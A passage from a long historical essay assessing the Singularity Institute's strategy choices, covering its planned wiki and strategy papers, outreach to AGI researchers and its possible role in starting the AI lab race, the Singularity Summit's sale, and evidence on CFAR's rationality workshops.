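Wei Dai, who had proposed the three cheaper alternatives that Muehlhauser said were already under way, worried that Muehlhauser's series of posts tended to explain the basics very carefully and then stop before reaching anything new. A wiki of 110 articles, many on standard topics such as game theory and probability, could easily have done the same. The person who ran FHI's wiki thought that at most a dozen well-kept pages, with links to the advanced material, would be enough.

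One of Dai's alternatives, improving LessWrong's existing wiki, prevailed at least at first. *AI risk-related improvements to the LW wiki* (2012) credits Dai with the idea and thanks eleven people for writing or expanding articles. One reader then listed twelve missing articles, and another, Alex Mennen, wrote seven of them. Mennen later co-wrote a MIRI paper on predicting AGI, published in 2013. This one case suggests that Muehlhauser was too pessimistic about volunteers, though it does not prove that they could have written everything.

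The Institute described the improved pages as preparation for the scholarly wiki, which it never built. Years later a reader returned to the proposal to ask why, and complained that research on AI risk was still scattered and hard for newcomers to navigate. Others have since tried similar projects. Longterm Wiki's *About This Wiki* describes a site meant to help funders decide where "the next marginal dollar or researcher-hour" should go, and names earlier projects such as Arbital and Stampy.

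### What the money bought

The Institute's main strategy paper from these years, "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", set out the assumptions behind an intelligence explosion, the evidence for them, and why such an event would matter. Salamon and Bostrom wrote the abstract in January 2011, but Muehlhauser had replaced Bostrom as co-author by the time a draft was ready. A preprint was online by the end of March 2012, and the book containing the paper came out in 2013. Vance complained of this kind of delay, about two years in this case, though people who read the website could see the preprint sooner. One reader who responded to Muehlhauser's request for comments, *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, ‘Intelligence Explosion’*, called the paper among the clearest and best argued on the subject. Yudkowsky later recommended it as a compact overview for people waiting for Bostrom's book.

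This praise came from people who were already interested, and there is little other evidence. MIRI's *2013 in review: strategic and expository research* (2014) says that the organisation had no quantitative way of measuring whether such work met its goals. It did have web traffic figures, which showed about 15,500 unique page views for a blog post, "When Will AI Be Created?", and about 3,500 for Yudkowsky's long paper on the economics of an intelligence explosion, not counting downloads of the PDF. An in-depth post took 10 to 60 hours of work, which would cost between $250 and $1,500 at the wiki's hourly rate. The Institute could have bought at least thirteen such posts for the price of Briggs's paper. Interviews with experts took only a few hours each, and Muehlhauser thought they were the most efficient way to achieve some of his goals, including getting to know researchers who might help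 later.

In the same review, Muehlhauser was pessimistic about finding new answers. He wrote that it might take ten PhD theses' worth of work to get a "2:1 Bayesian update" on a question that mattered to strategy, meaning evidence twice as likely if a claim is true as if it is false. A study that is right two times in three gives evidence of this strength, and in the invented example it was worth about a seventh of the budget. If a thesis takes four years and a researcher costs $36,000 a year, as Salamon did, ten theses cost $1.44 million. That would be worth spending only for someone directing more than about $10 million. The numbers are rough and the example is artificial, but they show why strategic research suited a large funder, or a whole field, better than a charity with half a million dollars a year.

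Letting universities pay for the theses was a cheaper way to get them. Muehlhauser reported that graduate students were asking for projects on superintelligence strategy, and he planned to publish short descriptions of some. Beckstead had already written a philosophy dissertation on the importance of the far future, partly because of conversations with FHI.

MIRI had already cut back on strategy. In April 2013 it still considered good strategic research very valuable, but described it as "difficult to purchase". Few people knew enough to do it, and newcomers could not easily catch up because so little of the existing analysis was written down. The wiki might have helped with that, but MIRI also doubted that more explanatory work of the kind it could easily buy was worth much, given the forthcoming survey and book. Ten months later Muehlhauser had come to think that explaining finished research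 was usually worth more per hour than doing new strategic research, because MIRI and FHI had such a large backlog to explain.

Academics also responded faster to mathematics. Readers had to accept several debatable assumptions before a strategy paper seemed worth discussing, but a mathematician could enjoy a well-stated problem without caring about AI risk. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, commented on a draft of one mathematical result within hours of MIRI posting it.

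Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) did much of what the Institute had wanted from its own papers and wiki, by setting out the argument at length under the name of an Oxford philosopher. Scholars outside the Institute's circle took it seriously enough to argue with it. MIRI drew attention to a critical review by Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, who objected among other things to the idea of intelligence as a single quantity that could grow without limit. Thorstad (2024) named Bostrom and Chalmers as philosophers who had defended the singularity hypothesis at length.

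MIRI's staff spent more than 100 hours in 2013 commenting on Bostrom's drafts. At $25 an hour, that is about $2,500, an eighth of the grant to Briggs. Nobody has shown how much the comments improved the book, so MIRI can't claim much credit for its influence. But if they improved it even slightly, they were probably a better use of money than most of the papers. In mid-2014, MIRI decided to finish its few pending strategic projects and leave most such work to FHI.

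## Would persuading AI researchers make AI safer or only faster?

Talking to the people who might build AGI looked like the easiest of the Institute's options. In a LessWrong discussion in November 2012, one reader called promoting safety a "clear winning strategy" because it needed only ordinary skills, such as networking and persuasion, and almost nothing could go wrong. Another replied that it could easily backfire, since a researcher who heard how powerful AGI would be might work harder to build it.

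### The proposal of 2 June 2012

In *Raising safety-consciousness among AGI researchers*, Muehlhauser suggested approaching highly competent people who were working on something close to AGI. He named Josh Tenenbaum, who built computer models of human learning at MIT; Shane Legg, who had co-founded the AI company DeepMind; and Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Switzerland who was trying to simulate a brain. He listed conversations, introductory papers, the scholarly wiki and the short primers as ways to reach them.

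Chris Hallquist supported the plan because he thought Google was much more likely than the Institute to develop powerful AI. This was a good argument, because if someone else built AGI, the Institute's theory would be useless unless the builders knew about it and wanted to use it. John Maxwell preferred to start with the few researchers who were already most sympathetic, since they could correct the Institute's views and explain how to persuade the rest. A less friendly reader called the plan propaganda to slow down competitors, and thought it would be better to work on public opinion because companies took more notice of their customers.

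One critic thought the Institute could do the most harm through outreach, by making concern about safety look like "crankery". As an example, the critic cited some of the Institute's supporters, who argued that the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics was the simplest and therefore the most likely to be correct. The critic considered the argument sloppy and expected a competent expert who noticed the flaws to distrust the same people on AI. One reader thought the point too subtle to condemn an organisation for, but Carl Shulman agreed with part of the criticism. The wider worry was reasonable, because a researcher who has dismissed a bad argument for AI safety may not listen to a better one later.

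### Scientists who gave up dangerous work

Besides Rotblat and Berg, the Institute's study of concerned scientists had found Michael Michaud, who resigned from SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, partly because he worried that trying to contact aliens might be dangerous. *A brief history of ethically concerned scientists*, which appeared on LessWrong in early 2013, seems to have come from this study. It describes about a dozen people, from Leonardo da Vinci, who kept his submarine plans secret, to the programmer Bill Joy.

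Berg's story is the most encouraging for anyone planning outreach, because a few conversations with him led to changes across a whole field. In 1972 he was preparing to put the genome of a virus possibly linked to cancer into *E. coli*, a common bacterium. Robert Pollack heard about the experiment and helped convince him to stop. Berg then campaigned for a temporary moratorium on such work, and in 1975 a conference of 140 experts met at Asilomar in California to decide on guidelines. But Berg had to worry about a specific bacterium escaping from a laboratory, while the Institute was asking AI researchers to worry about a machine that nobody knew how to build. Berg could also cancel his experiment without giving up his career.

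The other stories are less encouraging. Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in 1944, when it became clear that Germany would not develop an atomic bomb, but the project continued. Joy became alarmed in 1998 after Ray Kurzweil gave him a preprint of a book about intelligent machines. He wrote a widely read article on the danger and later moved into investing in green technology, but this did little to slow AI research. Leó Szilárd's case is the most worrying, because his fear of a Nazi bomb led him to help persuade the American government to start building its own. In 1945 he petitioned in vain against using it on Japan.

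These stories can't show how often a warning works, because the study looked for scientists who had acted on their concerns. To estimate the success rate, the Institute would also have needed to know how many scientists heard similar warnings and continued their work.

### How much did Moshe Looks prove?

The proposal originally gave one example of success, Moshe Looks, whom it described as the head of Google's AGI team, "now quite safety conscious, and a Singularity Institute supporter". Tallinn also cited Looks in his 2011 conversation with Karnofsky, saying that Looks had told a conference in Oxford that AI developers should listen to Yudkowsky, "even if it’s annoying to admit that he’s right!"

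Readers were not satisfied. One asked whether Looks had done anything to make the team's work less dangerous. Another was Alexander Kruel, whose interviews with AI researchers and others about risk were later collected in *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020). Kruel wrote that Looks had claimed in January to be "merely aware" of the Institute, and wondered where the job title came from. Muehlhauser referred both readers to an update, and the sentence about Looks is no longer in the post.

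At best, the Institute could point to a Google researcher, Looks, who had praised Yudkowsky in public. Looks may not have needed much persuading, since the Institute's blog had reportedly once listed him as a scientific adviser. The Institute had slightly better evidence that academics were paying attention. In the discussion under *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar*, a sceptic complained that the Institute's ideas had generated no academic interest, then withdrew the remark after someone pointed out that recent editions of the standard AI textbook discussed them.

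### Is a worried researcher enough?

Yudkowsky's main objection to the 2011 Minicamp model was that being careful is not enough. A researcher who knew how to build an AGI might not know how to build a safe one, which could require completely different methods. At most, anyone could ask such a researcher to retire or start again on a harder problem, and somebody else would then make the breakthrough. He compared this to dealing cards from a deck until the ace of spades turns up. Persuasion removes some of the cards, but the only way to win is for another group to finish a Friendly AI first.

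The delay depends on what share of researchers would stop. If 30% would, an average of 0.3 ÷ 0.7 = 0.43 potential discoverers would stop before one carried on. If 90% would, the average would be nine. The Minicamp model treated persuading 30% of researchers as removing 30% of the risk, but in Yudkowsky's view it might delay AI by only a few months or years. Competition reduces the benefit further, which is why Guy Srinivasan cut the estimate about tenfold.

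Supporters of outreach reasonably replied that the researchers they persuaded could work on safety, not just stop their existing work. Universities employed far more clever people than the Institute ever would, and already had the money to let them work on problems they found interesting. Persuading some of them to work on safety would help safety research finish before AI development did. In *Publish AI Research Guidelines*, a LessWrong contributor suggested asking even less of researchers, who might more readily change the direction of their work than abandon it. The Institute could publish a list of useful directions. Somebody would first have to understand every major branch of AI well enough to judge it, and decide whether to name the dangerous ones, since that would tell careless researchers where to look.

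### Speeding up safety more than capability

The Institute could judge any such plan by the idea of differential intellectual progress. Muehlhauser and Salamon argued in their paper on the intelligence explosion that the first superhuman AI had to be safe, because humanity might not get a second chance. Safety research therefore had to reach its goal before capability research did. Speeding up both by the same proportion does not change which finishes first, so an intervention helps only if it speeds up safety research by a larger proportion.

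Suppose making AGI safe takes 280 researcher-years and has 10 researchers working on it, while building AGI takes 30,000 researcher-years and has 1,000. The safety work will be finished in 28 years and AGI will arrive in 30. If everyone works 20% faster, those times fall to 23.3 and 25 years, and the safety work is still finished first. If only the capability researchers work 20% faster, AGI arrives in 25 years, three years before the safety work is finished.

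The example also contains the best argument for outreach. One new safety researcher speeds up safety by 10%, but it would take 100 new capability researchers to speed up capability by the same proportion. Because the safety field is so small, a campaign could draw dozens of people into capability research for each one it draws into safety and still speed up safety by a larger proportion.

### Hearing "powerful" but not "dangerous"

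The reader who disagreed about the "clear winning strategy" cited confirmation bias, people's tendency to accept whatever fits what they already think. Many AI researchers probably expected their AGI to be both powerful and safe. The Institute wanted to tell them that it would be powerful and dangerous, and could not leave out the power because much of the danger came from it. Researchers might accept that AGI would be powerful and ignore the danger. About half of those interviewed on LessWrong seemed to think that a machine would turn out moral whatever its makers put into it. The reader thought that even if persuasion corrected half of the people who made that mistake, there might be no net gain if the others worked harder.

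Suppose the Institute talks to 100 of the 1,000 capability researchers in the earlier example. One of them moves to safety, so the safety work will now take 280 ÷ 11 = 25.5 years. Twenty others conclude only that AGI will be powerful, and double their output. The capability side now does the work of 1,019 people, and AGI arrives in 29.4 years. The safety researchers' lead has grown from two years to about four, even though twenty people misunderstood the message and only one acted on it.

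Now suppose that one of the twenty starts a company and hires 200 people who would not otherwise have worked on AGI. AGI then arrives in 24.6 years, about ten months before safety is ready, so the campaign has turned a success into a catastrophe. One founder reversed the result, although the extra work of all twenty had made little difference. The other 79 listeners have no effect in either case, even if they all fully agree. The example probably overstates the benefit of outreach, because it treats researchers as interchangeable. If the Institute was right that hardly anyone could do Friendly AI research, the one convert might add much less than 10%.

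Some people have since reacted roughly as the reader feared. In 2025 several researchers who knew the arguments about AI risk very well left Epoch, a group that studies AI trends, to start a company that would help automate work. A defender said they did not find the case for AI risk strong and expected explosive economic growth to bring abundance.

But even a founder who fully accepts the danger can speed up AGI, because they may conclude that careful people should build it before careless ones do. Szilárd reasoned similarly about the bomb. The objection is therefore stronger than the reader made it.

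### Would an earlier AGI be safer?

Ben Goertzel chaired an AGI company called Novamente and had founded the main series of AGI conferences. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) began with what the two agreed on, including that humanity was on a risky course. In a paper published a month later, Goertzel recommended developing advanced AGI "sooner not later".

In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) sought to improve the odds of a Friendly AI, which they did not believe anyone could guarantee. They wanted AGI and the theory of its ethics to develop together, so that people could revise their ideas at each stage. This requires slow progress, which they saw as a reason to start early. Because computers, programming languages and algorithms keep improving, they expected the same AGI design to take longer to develop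 in 2012 than in 2022. If serious work began only after the tools had become very good, people who cared little about ethics could rush to AGI by brute force. They thought governments were very unlikely to prevent this by banning the research.

The two sides would choose differently between two hypothetical timelines. With an early start, AGI arrives in 25 years, and researchers have crude prototypes for the last 15. With a late start, AGI arrives in 35 years, but better computers shorten the prototype stage to three years. Someone who thinks safety is mainly a mathematical problem would prefer the late start, because it gives mathematicians ten more years. Someone who thinks researchers can learn about safety only by experimenting on real systems would prefer the early start, because it gives them five times as long with the prototypes.

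Goertzel and Pitt were largely right about experiments, since most safety researchers now work on trained models. They also correctly expected more money to go to AGI ethics once AGI research produced exciting results. But their argument depends on tools improving at the same rate no matter when AGI work starts. AI companies have since become some of the largest buyers of advanced chips, and their spending has paid for much faster hardware. Early success therefore sped up the later stages, which Goertzel and Pitt had hoped to keep slow. They also had a reason to favor their conclusion, because they were building OpenCog, an open-source AGI that the Institute had helped to found.

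### DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

Legg became the most important of the three people Muehlhauser named, but the 2012 proposal can't have been the source of his views. Goertzel and Pitt cite blog posts from September 2006 in which he criticised Friendly AI, one titled "Friendly AI is bunk", so he had known the Institute's ideas for years. Shortly before starting DeepMind, he suggested on LessWrong that a parent company could back several promising AGI teams while developing ideas about safety in the background. According to NZEdge's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg*, he spoke candidly about the risks of AI in a 2011 interview on LessWrong, a year after DeepMind was formed.

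Legg remained concerned as DeepMind grew. TIME reports that he often talked to job applicants about how soon AGI might arrive and its possible risks, to see how they reacted. Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, said that conversations with him had made her worry about her children's future. She took the job anyway, which suggests that DeepMind, at least, could warn people frankly about AGI and still recruit them to build it.

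People close to the Institute also helped DeepMind get started. Its investors included Tallinn and Peter Thiel, whom the founders met through the Singularity Summit. When Google bought the company in January 2014, readers of the LessWrong thread *Google may be trying to take over the world* hoped that Legg and Tallinn would explain their fears to Google. One was relieved that the deal included an ethics board. Google did not say who sat on it, so outsiders could not tell whether it made any difference.

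The founders of OpenAI also gave safety as a motive. In early 2015 Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, and recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He started OpenAI that December with Elon Musk and others. Musk's reasoning was the same as Szilárd's. He has often said that he wanted OpenAI to be a counterweight to Google, which by then owned DeepMind, another laboratory whose founders feared AI.

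The best evidence that the Institute helped to start the race comes from Altman, who wrote on Twitter in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funded when few investors took AGI seriously, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was in a position to know about OpenAI, but he was also teasing a fierce critic, and he did not say whether he would have founded a laboratory without Yudkowsky's warnings.

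Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, doubted the Institute's case when he joined Karnofsky's call with Tallinn in May 2011. Tallinn compared work on Friendly AI to defusing a bomb. Amodei answered that there might be no bomb, or one that looked very different from what they imagined, and that trying to defuse it might set it off. He also thought Google or Facebook might soon make discoveries that changed everyone's picture of intelligent systems.

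Five years later Amodei was the first author of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a joint paper by researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Introducing it in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) wrote that most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative" and that safety research needed to start from real machine learning. The paper had a direct link to the Institute through Paul Christiano, a co-author who had been a research associate there, but it was influential partly because it was so unlike the Institute's work.

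Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. They thought safety researchers needed to study models close to the most advanced ones, so they planned to build such models without racing ahead of other companies. Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, who funded Open Philanthropy, were early investors. By February 2026 Anthropic was worth $380 billion and was developing some of the most capable models. One critic told Tallinn that Anthropic would have been harder to start without his and Moskovitz's money, but conceded that it could probably have raised a few hundred million dollars from other investors. Tallinn's policy was to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. This does more good than harm only if the grants change a lot and the investment changes little, for instance because others would have invested anyway.

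The documents show that Legg knew the Institute's arguments before he co-founded DeepMind, that the Institute's donors invested in two of the three laboratories, and that Altman credited Yudkowsky with influencing the third. They do not show how much later the laboratories would have appeared without the Institute, or whether less careful people would have run them. A commenter under *the ai people have been right a lot* doubted that the AI safety movement had clearly improved the course of AI, noting that films such as *2001* and *The Terminator* had spread the idea of dangerous machines long before. If so, the Institute deserves less credit for the concern about AI and less blame for the race to build it. That argument applies less to the investments, because few people in 2010 would fund a company that said it was trying to build AGI.

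The laboratories now employ far more safety researchers than the Institute ever did. Differential progress, however, requires safety research to grow faster than capability research, and the companies do not publish comparable figures for the two. OpenAI made an unusually specific promise in July 2023. It committed a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a new team working on how to control superintelligent AI, but disbanded the team less than a year later.

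## Why keep the Singularity Summit and spin off rationality training?

In August 2011 the Institute planned to keep its annual conference and hand its rationality courses to a new organisation. Both programmes brought in supporters and recruits, but they differed in cost and in how much staff time they would need as they grew.

### What the Summit brought in

The Summit was free for its first two years. According to *SIAI*, the donor's study of the tax filings, the 2007 event cost $101,577. In 2008 the Institute started charging for registration and accepting sponsors, and in 2010 the event made a surplus. The donor concluded that if the Summit persuaded anyone to support work on existential risk, the benefits were "effectively free".

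The Singularity Institute wrote in its 2011 plan that three Summit speakers had gone on to do important work related to its mission: the philosopher David Chalmers, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro and the economist James Miller. It did not say whether they would have done this work anyway. Tallinn told Karnofsky that the Summit was valuable as a place to discuss and spread the ideas. Despite his doubts about donating, Karnofsky decided to attend in 2010, and in his GiveWell post he suggested that interested readers consider attending too.

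Karnofsky was less impressed by the list of speakers. In his notes on the interview with the Institute's staff, he wrote that many impressive people had loose connections to the Institute, such as speaking at the Summit, but few explicitly endorsed its mission and its ability to achieve it (Karnofsky 2011). This was a fair point, since people accept invitations to speak for many reasons.

The Summit's most important result may have been introducing DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel. No organiser could have planned such a meeting, and whether it counts in the Summit's favour depends on DeepMind's effect on AI safety.

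### How do you rank something that makes a profit?

A cost-effectiveness ranking divides the good an activity does by what it costs. This works for a paper or a salary, but not for a profitable conference. Suppose a Summit costs $300,000, takes in $310,000 and does 50 units of good. Its net cost is −$10,000, so it does 50 ÷ −10,000 = −0.005 units of good per dollar, which ranks it below an activity that achieves nothing. If it did twice as much good, its score would fall to −0.01. If it broke even, its score would be undefined because its net cost would be zero.

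This is probably one reason Muehlhauser left the Summit out of his nine proposals in 2012. But the Institute still had to decide whether to run it, and the main drawback was the employee time it required.

Amy Willey organised the Summit and earned about $50,000 a year. If she spent half the year on the Summit and the accounts did not charge that time to the event, the $10,000 profit in the example becomes a $15,000 loss. The Summit then does 50 ÷ 15,000 = 0.0033 units of good per dollar, which a donor can compare with the figure for a paper.

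The tax filings do not show whether this happened, because the Institute spread its programme costs over several categories of expense. But the real profit was small too, so a few months of uncounted work could have turned it into a loss. The true cost was higher still if the organiser could have done other work worth more than the salary.

### Why training had to leave first

The Institute said it was giving up rationality training to focus on Friendly AI research. In the LessWrong discussion *Singularity Institute Strategic Plan 2011* (2011), a reader asked why the same reasoning did not apply to the Summit, and added that a suspicious person might guess there was an internal dispute in which some staff opposed keeping the training and nobody opposed the Summit. The reader later explained that the Institute should explain in the plan how the Summit fitted the new focus when the training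 did not, and that they were not proposing to give up the Summit.

Another reader gave the best answer, saying that the Summit and rationality training would grow differently. If training went well, every major city might have a course that paid for itself. The reader wrote that this would be "awesome" but could also take up all of the Institute's attention. The staff member who replied to the original question endorsed this comment.

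According to Salamon's *Minicamps on Rationality and Awesomeness* (2012), each 2012 camp takes about five full-time people more than a month to prepare, and about 25 people attend. At that rate, teaching 1,000 people would take 200 months of work, or nearly 17 people working for a year. The Summit reached 1,000 people every year with a much smaller staff, although each attendee got far less attention.

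A third reader thought the split would also suit donors. People who gave to the Institute expected it to spend the money on AI and related work, including the Summit. But many people who cared about clear thinking regarded the singularity as a fringe belief, and a separate organisation could appeal to them without having to defend that belief.

These were good reasons for a split, but at first the split took up more of the staff's time. In *Revisiting SI's 2011 Strategic Plan* (2012), Muehlhauser called the launch of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) "perhaps the single most impressive thing" the Institute did that year. He also wrote that the Institute was somewhat behind where he had hoped it would be, largely because it had "poured so much into launching CFAR". Yudkowsky, Salamon and Muehlhauser were all listed as instructors for the 2012 camps.

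### Did the 2011 camps work?

The first Minicamp took place in Berkeley from 28 May to 4 June 2011, and the Boot Camp was due to run from June to the middle of August. The announcement, *Mini-camp on Rationality, Awesomeness, and Existential Risk* (2011), promised practical exercises, karaoke, body language skills and an inside look at the Institute. On the last day of the Minicamp, the participants filled in an anonymous survey:

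| Question, answered from 0 to 10 | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Are you glad you came? | 10 | 9.3 |
| Will your life go significantly differently because you came? | 7.5 | 6.9 |
| Has your epistemic rationality improved? | 7 | 6.9 |
| Have you gained social skills? | 7.5 | 7.2 |

The Institute soon described the Minicamp as wildly successful, and readers complained that it lacked the evidence to say so. One suspected that participants had mistaken spending a week with impressive people for becoming impressive themselves. A participant replied with a list of changes, such as saving over $1,000 by negotiating and deciding to graduate early after some rough calculations.

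Salamon explained that she had meant success in the sense of a good conference, and that the real test would come later. The participants and a comparison group had answered a long survey about income, happiness and relationships, and would answer it again after a year. But the participants were the 25 people the Institute had most wanted, while the comparison group were applicants who had passed the first round of selection and failed the last. If the 25 would have raised their incomes by 10% without the camp, and the rejected applicants by 5%, the camp would appear to have raised incomes by five percentage points when it had no effect on them. Salamon conceded that this weakened the data, and said the Institute planned to admit people at random to some later events.

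When the Institute advertised the 2012 camps with the same survey results, somebody asked for evidence that a Christian retreat could not produce just as easily. Yudkowsky answered that a participant had volunteered to carry out the one-year follow-up, and that people almost never volunteer and then follow through. Another reader replied that someone who came home from a retreat "on fire for God" might well volunteer too. That reader was right, because volunteering shows that the camp inspired loyalty, and a retreat can also inspire loyalty without making anyone reason better.

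To its credit, the Institute also published the participants' anonymous complaints when a reader asked for them. But even excellent survey results would not have shown a donor who cared about AI whether the camps reduced AI risk, because people can become happier and better organised without doing anything about it. One participant reported that very few of the others were strongly committed to reducing existential risk, and that many were sceptical of it. The 2012 camps dropped "Existential Risk" from their title and made conversations about it optional.

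Unlike the Summit, the camps needed a subsidy. Participants paid $650 each for a three-day camp in 2012, so 25 participants brought in $16,250. A staff member expected lodging and meals to cost about $115 per person for each of four nights, or $11,500, and five people at $3,000 a month added $15,000. The shortfall was about $10,250, or $410 per participant, before scholarships. The camps could therefore have been ranked by cost-effectiveness like any other use of a donation, but no one knew what they achieved.

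### Should a sceptical donor have funded CFAR?

In July 2012 a LessWrong reader asked how donors could know their money would not just pay for movement-building that led to no real progress. Yudkowsky replied that anyone who had read his work and still doubted his ability to find good mathematical problems "should probably fund CFAR instead".

This was generous advice from the founder of a charity, but it helped only some sceptics. A donor who thought the Institute's research was worthless had little reason to pay to find more people to do it. Giving to CFAR made sense for donors who expected its graduates to do good elsewhere, such as at a university or an AI company, or who valued better thinking for its own sake. They also had to believe that the training worked, and there was less evidence for that than for Yudkowsky's ability, since he had at least published a good deal that donors could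 read.

Another commenter in the same discussion doubted that the training addressed the right problems. Psychologists had shown that spinning a wheel of fortune affects people's guesses about how many African countries belong to the United Nations. The commenter asked whether an error like that was anyone's biggest problem, and thought that LessWrong readers were already fairly good at avoiding such errors but suffered from more important kinds of irrationality. The camps did cover some other problems, including motivation and social confidence.

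### LessWrong and Harry Potter as recruiters

The Institute had cheaper ways of finding people than a week-long camp. In 2011 LessWrong had more than 100,000 unique visitors a month, and its readers met in over 25 places around the world. Yudkowsky was also publishing *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, an online novel in which Harry has learned to think like a scientist. Several people came to the Minicamp mainly because they had recently read it.

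The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) describes a volunteer, Ethan Dickinson, who became interested in rationality through the novel. Several years later he was transcribing videos of the 2012 Summit. One was a talk about CFAR by Julia Galef, an instructor there, that moved him to tears. Dickinson had gone from the novel to the Summit to CFAR, so it would be hard to credit any one of them with recruiting him.

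Very few LessWrong readers went on to do research. In the year to July 2012, the Institute added about six research associates and nearly a dozen remote researchers. Even if all of them had come from LessWrong, that would be roughly one recruit for every 5,500 monthly visitors. This was still a good result for a website written and run largely by volunteers. The novel had a less obvious drawback, which was that it took time Yudkowsky could have spent on Friendly AI.

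### The Summit changes hands

In July 2012, the Institute's fundraising appeal *SI's Summer 2012 Matching Drive Ends July 31st* (2012) still promised another Summit that autumn and a separate CFAR. The Institute had found corporate sponsors for 2011 and expected more for 2012, although it had tried to hold a Summit in Europe and could not fund it.

On 6 December 2012, Singularity University (2012) announced that it had acquired the Singularity Summit. It also bought the Institute's name and web domain, so the Institute had to find a new name. The Institute was to remain a co-producer of the Summit in some later years. Muehlhauser said the word "Singularity" had taken on a broader meaning since 2000, and that the money would help the Institute expand its technical research and hire mathematicians.

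Neither organisation gave the price in its announcement, so outsiders cannot tell whether the Institute got a good deal. But the sale solved the problem of valuing the Summit. The Institute exchanged an event that earned a little each year and took up an organiser's time for money it could spend on whatever it ranked highest.

The Institute lost control over the Summit's message. Singularity University planned a larger Summit based on the subjects it taught, which included energy, medicine, entrepreneurship and design as well as AI. A speaker on AI risk would have to compete with all of these. The Institute could accept that because it believed its community was now large enough to supply the researchers it needed. The reader who asked in 2011 why the Institute was keeping the Summit had asked a good question, because the need to focus on research was a reason to give up both programmes.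 The Summit's profits had only delayed the decision.

### What CFAR found out about its own courses

SPARC, a summer camp for mathematically talented students, first ran from 6 to 13 August 2012, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, and ran again in the next two summers. It closely resembled the two-week summer programme that the Institute's 2011 plan had made conditional on another $500,000 a year, but it was shorter and apparently needed less money.

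CFAR also ran a small randomised trial in 2012, which the Minicamp had lacked. One of its researchers later admitted that CFAR was slow to publish the results. *2015 Longitudinal Study* (Keys, 2015), which was larger, compared 135 people's answers shortly before a workshop with their answers about a year after it. It had no control group, because CFAR would have had to make people who wanted to attend wait a year.

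Their happiness rose by 0.19 standard deviations, enough to move an average participant to about the 58th percentile of the earlier scores. Satisfaction with work rose by 0.36. They also reported finding a useful new technique every 59 days instead of every 98. As in the 2012 trial, participants became more emotionally stable and more confident that they could handle problems. Income and hours worked did not change.

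The study found no improvement on measures of biased thinking either, but it was too weak to rule one out. In one question, Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Participants had to say whether a married person is looking at an unmarried person. The answer is yes, whether or not Anne is married. About 34% of those who saw the question before the workshop got it right, compared with 43% of those who saw it afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On three other tests, participants showed no clear bias before the workshop, so there was no measurable bias for it to correct.

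The positive results are uncertain too. Another 61 people completed the first survey but not the second, and they may have been less satisfied. Some people may also have signed up at a low point and recovered on their own. The study also did not set out to measure whether graduates formed more accurate beliefs or did more good in the world, which mattered most to donors worried about AI. CFAR later surveyed its alumni about their impact, but CFAR (2017) acknowledged how hard it was to guess what the alumni would have done otherwise.

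The best evidence for CFAR's effect on AI research concerns a few individuals. In 2015 it ran the MIRI Summer Fellows Program, a three-week course for MIRI, and Scott Garrabrant joined MIRI that December. In its case studies, CFAR credits Garrabrant with primary responsibility for logical induction, which Soares considered MIRI's most important result in five years. Garrabrant had already made progress on MIRI's problems as a graduate student at UCLA, but the course may have affected the decision to join. If it did, recruiting Garrabrant may have been worth more to MIRI than all the gains in happiness.

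Open Philanthropy, a funder, reached a similar view in *Center for Applied Rationality General Support*. It expressed doubts about CFAR's management and saw only limited improvement over two years, except possibly in the Summer Fellows Program. It also worried that CFAR might mainly attract people with no background in AI or machine learning.

Newer courses for people who want to work on AI safety have not solved the problem of measuring results. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the programmes with the most money tend to publish the fewest details. BlueDot Impact, for example, has raised $35 million and states that 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, but it does not define these roles or explain how it got the figure.

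### CFAR in 2025 and 2026

CFAR was active until 2020, by which time about 1,900 people had attended its longer programmes. According to Salamon's *What's going on at CFAR?* (2025), a large majority of CFAR's donations in those years came from people worried about AI, who gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI or because they thought it would otherwise help with AI risk. The hope in 2011 that a separate organisation could find its own supporters had therefore largely failed.

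Salamon thought this had harmed the teaching. She wrote that she had been frightened about AI all the time and had paid most attention to participants who might do safety research, donate, or spread the community's ideas. The new CFAR does not aim to recruit for AI safety. It employs its instructors part-time, and about a third of its workshop material is new. Some former colleagues doubted that it should restart, and Duncan Sabien, its former curriculum director, argued strongly against it in public.

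In November 2025 CFAR held its first standard workshop since 2022 (CFAR, *November 2025 Workshop Pilot Program*, 2025), followed by another near Austin in January. It had received $150,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $166,000 from a private donor during 2025, but said on its fundraising page that its appeal had fallen short of its goal. Salamon wrote that CFAR did not yet have a proven financial plan, and that if the new approach could not cover its costs she would close the organisation rather than return to its old approach. In June 2026, Kingsley and pregreene invited people to the next workshop, due to start on 30 September (*Upcoming CFAR Workshop*, 2026).

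## Was the Institute itself the right place to send the money?

A donor who had chosen Friendly AI research or the wiki still had to decide whether the Institute could do the work well. Karnofsky's notes from February 2011 gave donors little encouragement, because staff had told him they had no immediate plans for more money. He took this to mean that they were not yet asking GiveWell to recommend the Institute to new donors.

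### Who spoke for the Institute?

That answer was still drawing criticism ten months later, in December 2011, when Louie Helm, the Institute's director of development, published an appeal on LessWrong, *Singularity Institute $100,000 end-of-year fundraiser only 20% filled so far* (2011). A reader told donors to look at Karnofsky's notes first, and thought it a bad sign that the Institute had no plans for new money.

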